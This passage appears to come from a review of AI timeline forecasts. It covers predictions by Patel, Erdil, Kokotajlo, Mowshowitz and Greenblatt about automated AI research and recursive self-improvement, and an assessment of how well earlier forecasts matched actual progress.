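| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion driven by software alone | 10% to 20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would be surprised not to see something close to an automated researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, though he thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report.

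Earlier in the year, Patel had estimated that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel changed this estimate after watching AI go from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same persistence and ability to combine known ideas as solving those problems, and that progress in the field has needed little new theory. For example, researchers knew most of the ideas behind the transformer, the design that language models use, before its inventors combined them in 2017. If Patel is right, AI could automate research even while its judgement remained worse than a good scientist's.

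In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) thinks current models are not ready for most office jobs because they still lack basic learning abilities. The forecast for 2030 therefore depends on automated researchers finding a way to give models these abilities.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo about whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this feedback to continue through many large improvements, while Kokotajlo gives it a better than even chance. Without that feedback, progress depends on building more data centres and collecting more data, which take years. Erdil still expects a lot of progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on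 the Steam store. Many of those games take a person dozens of hours, so this would be a useful test of long plans outside software development.

### How good have the forecasts been?

Over the 18 months that Todd scored, nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the public. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months generally took six to 18 months.

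Most forecasters on one panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd predicted six hours, which looked about right in October. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Less than two years later, Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

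Forecasters have also sometimes expected progress too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon could reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. But Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, so those arguments were off by only about six months.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that put AI that reliably carries out long plans decades away simply because progress has usually been slow. It is weaker support for a date in 2027, because Todd covers a period in which progress sped up, so anyone who expected everything to happen sooner would have scored well. The forecasts were also much more accurate about the economy than about AI itself. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic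 output by late 2026.
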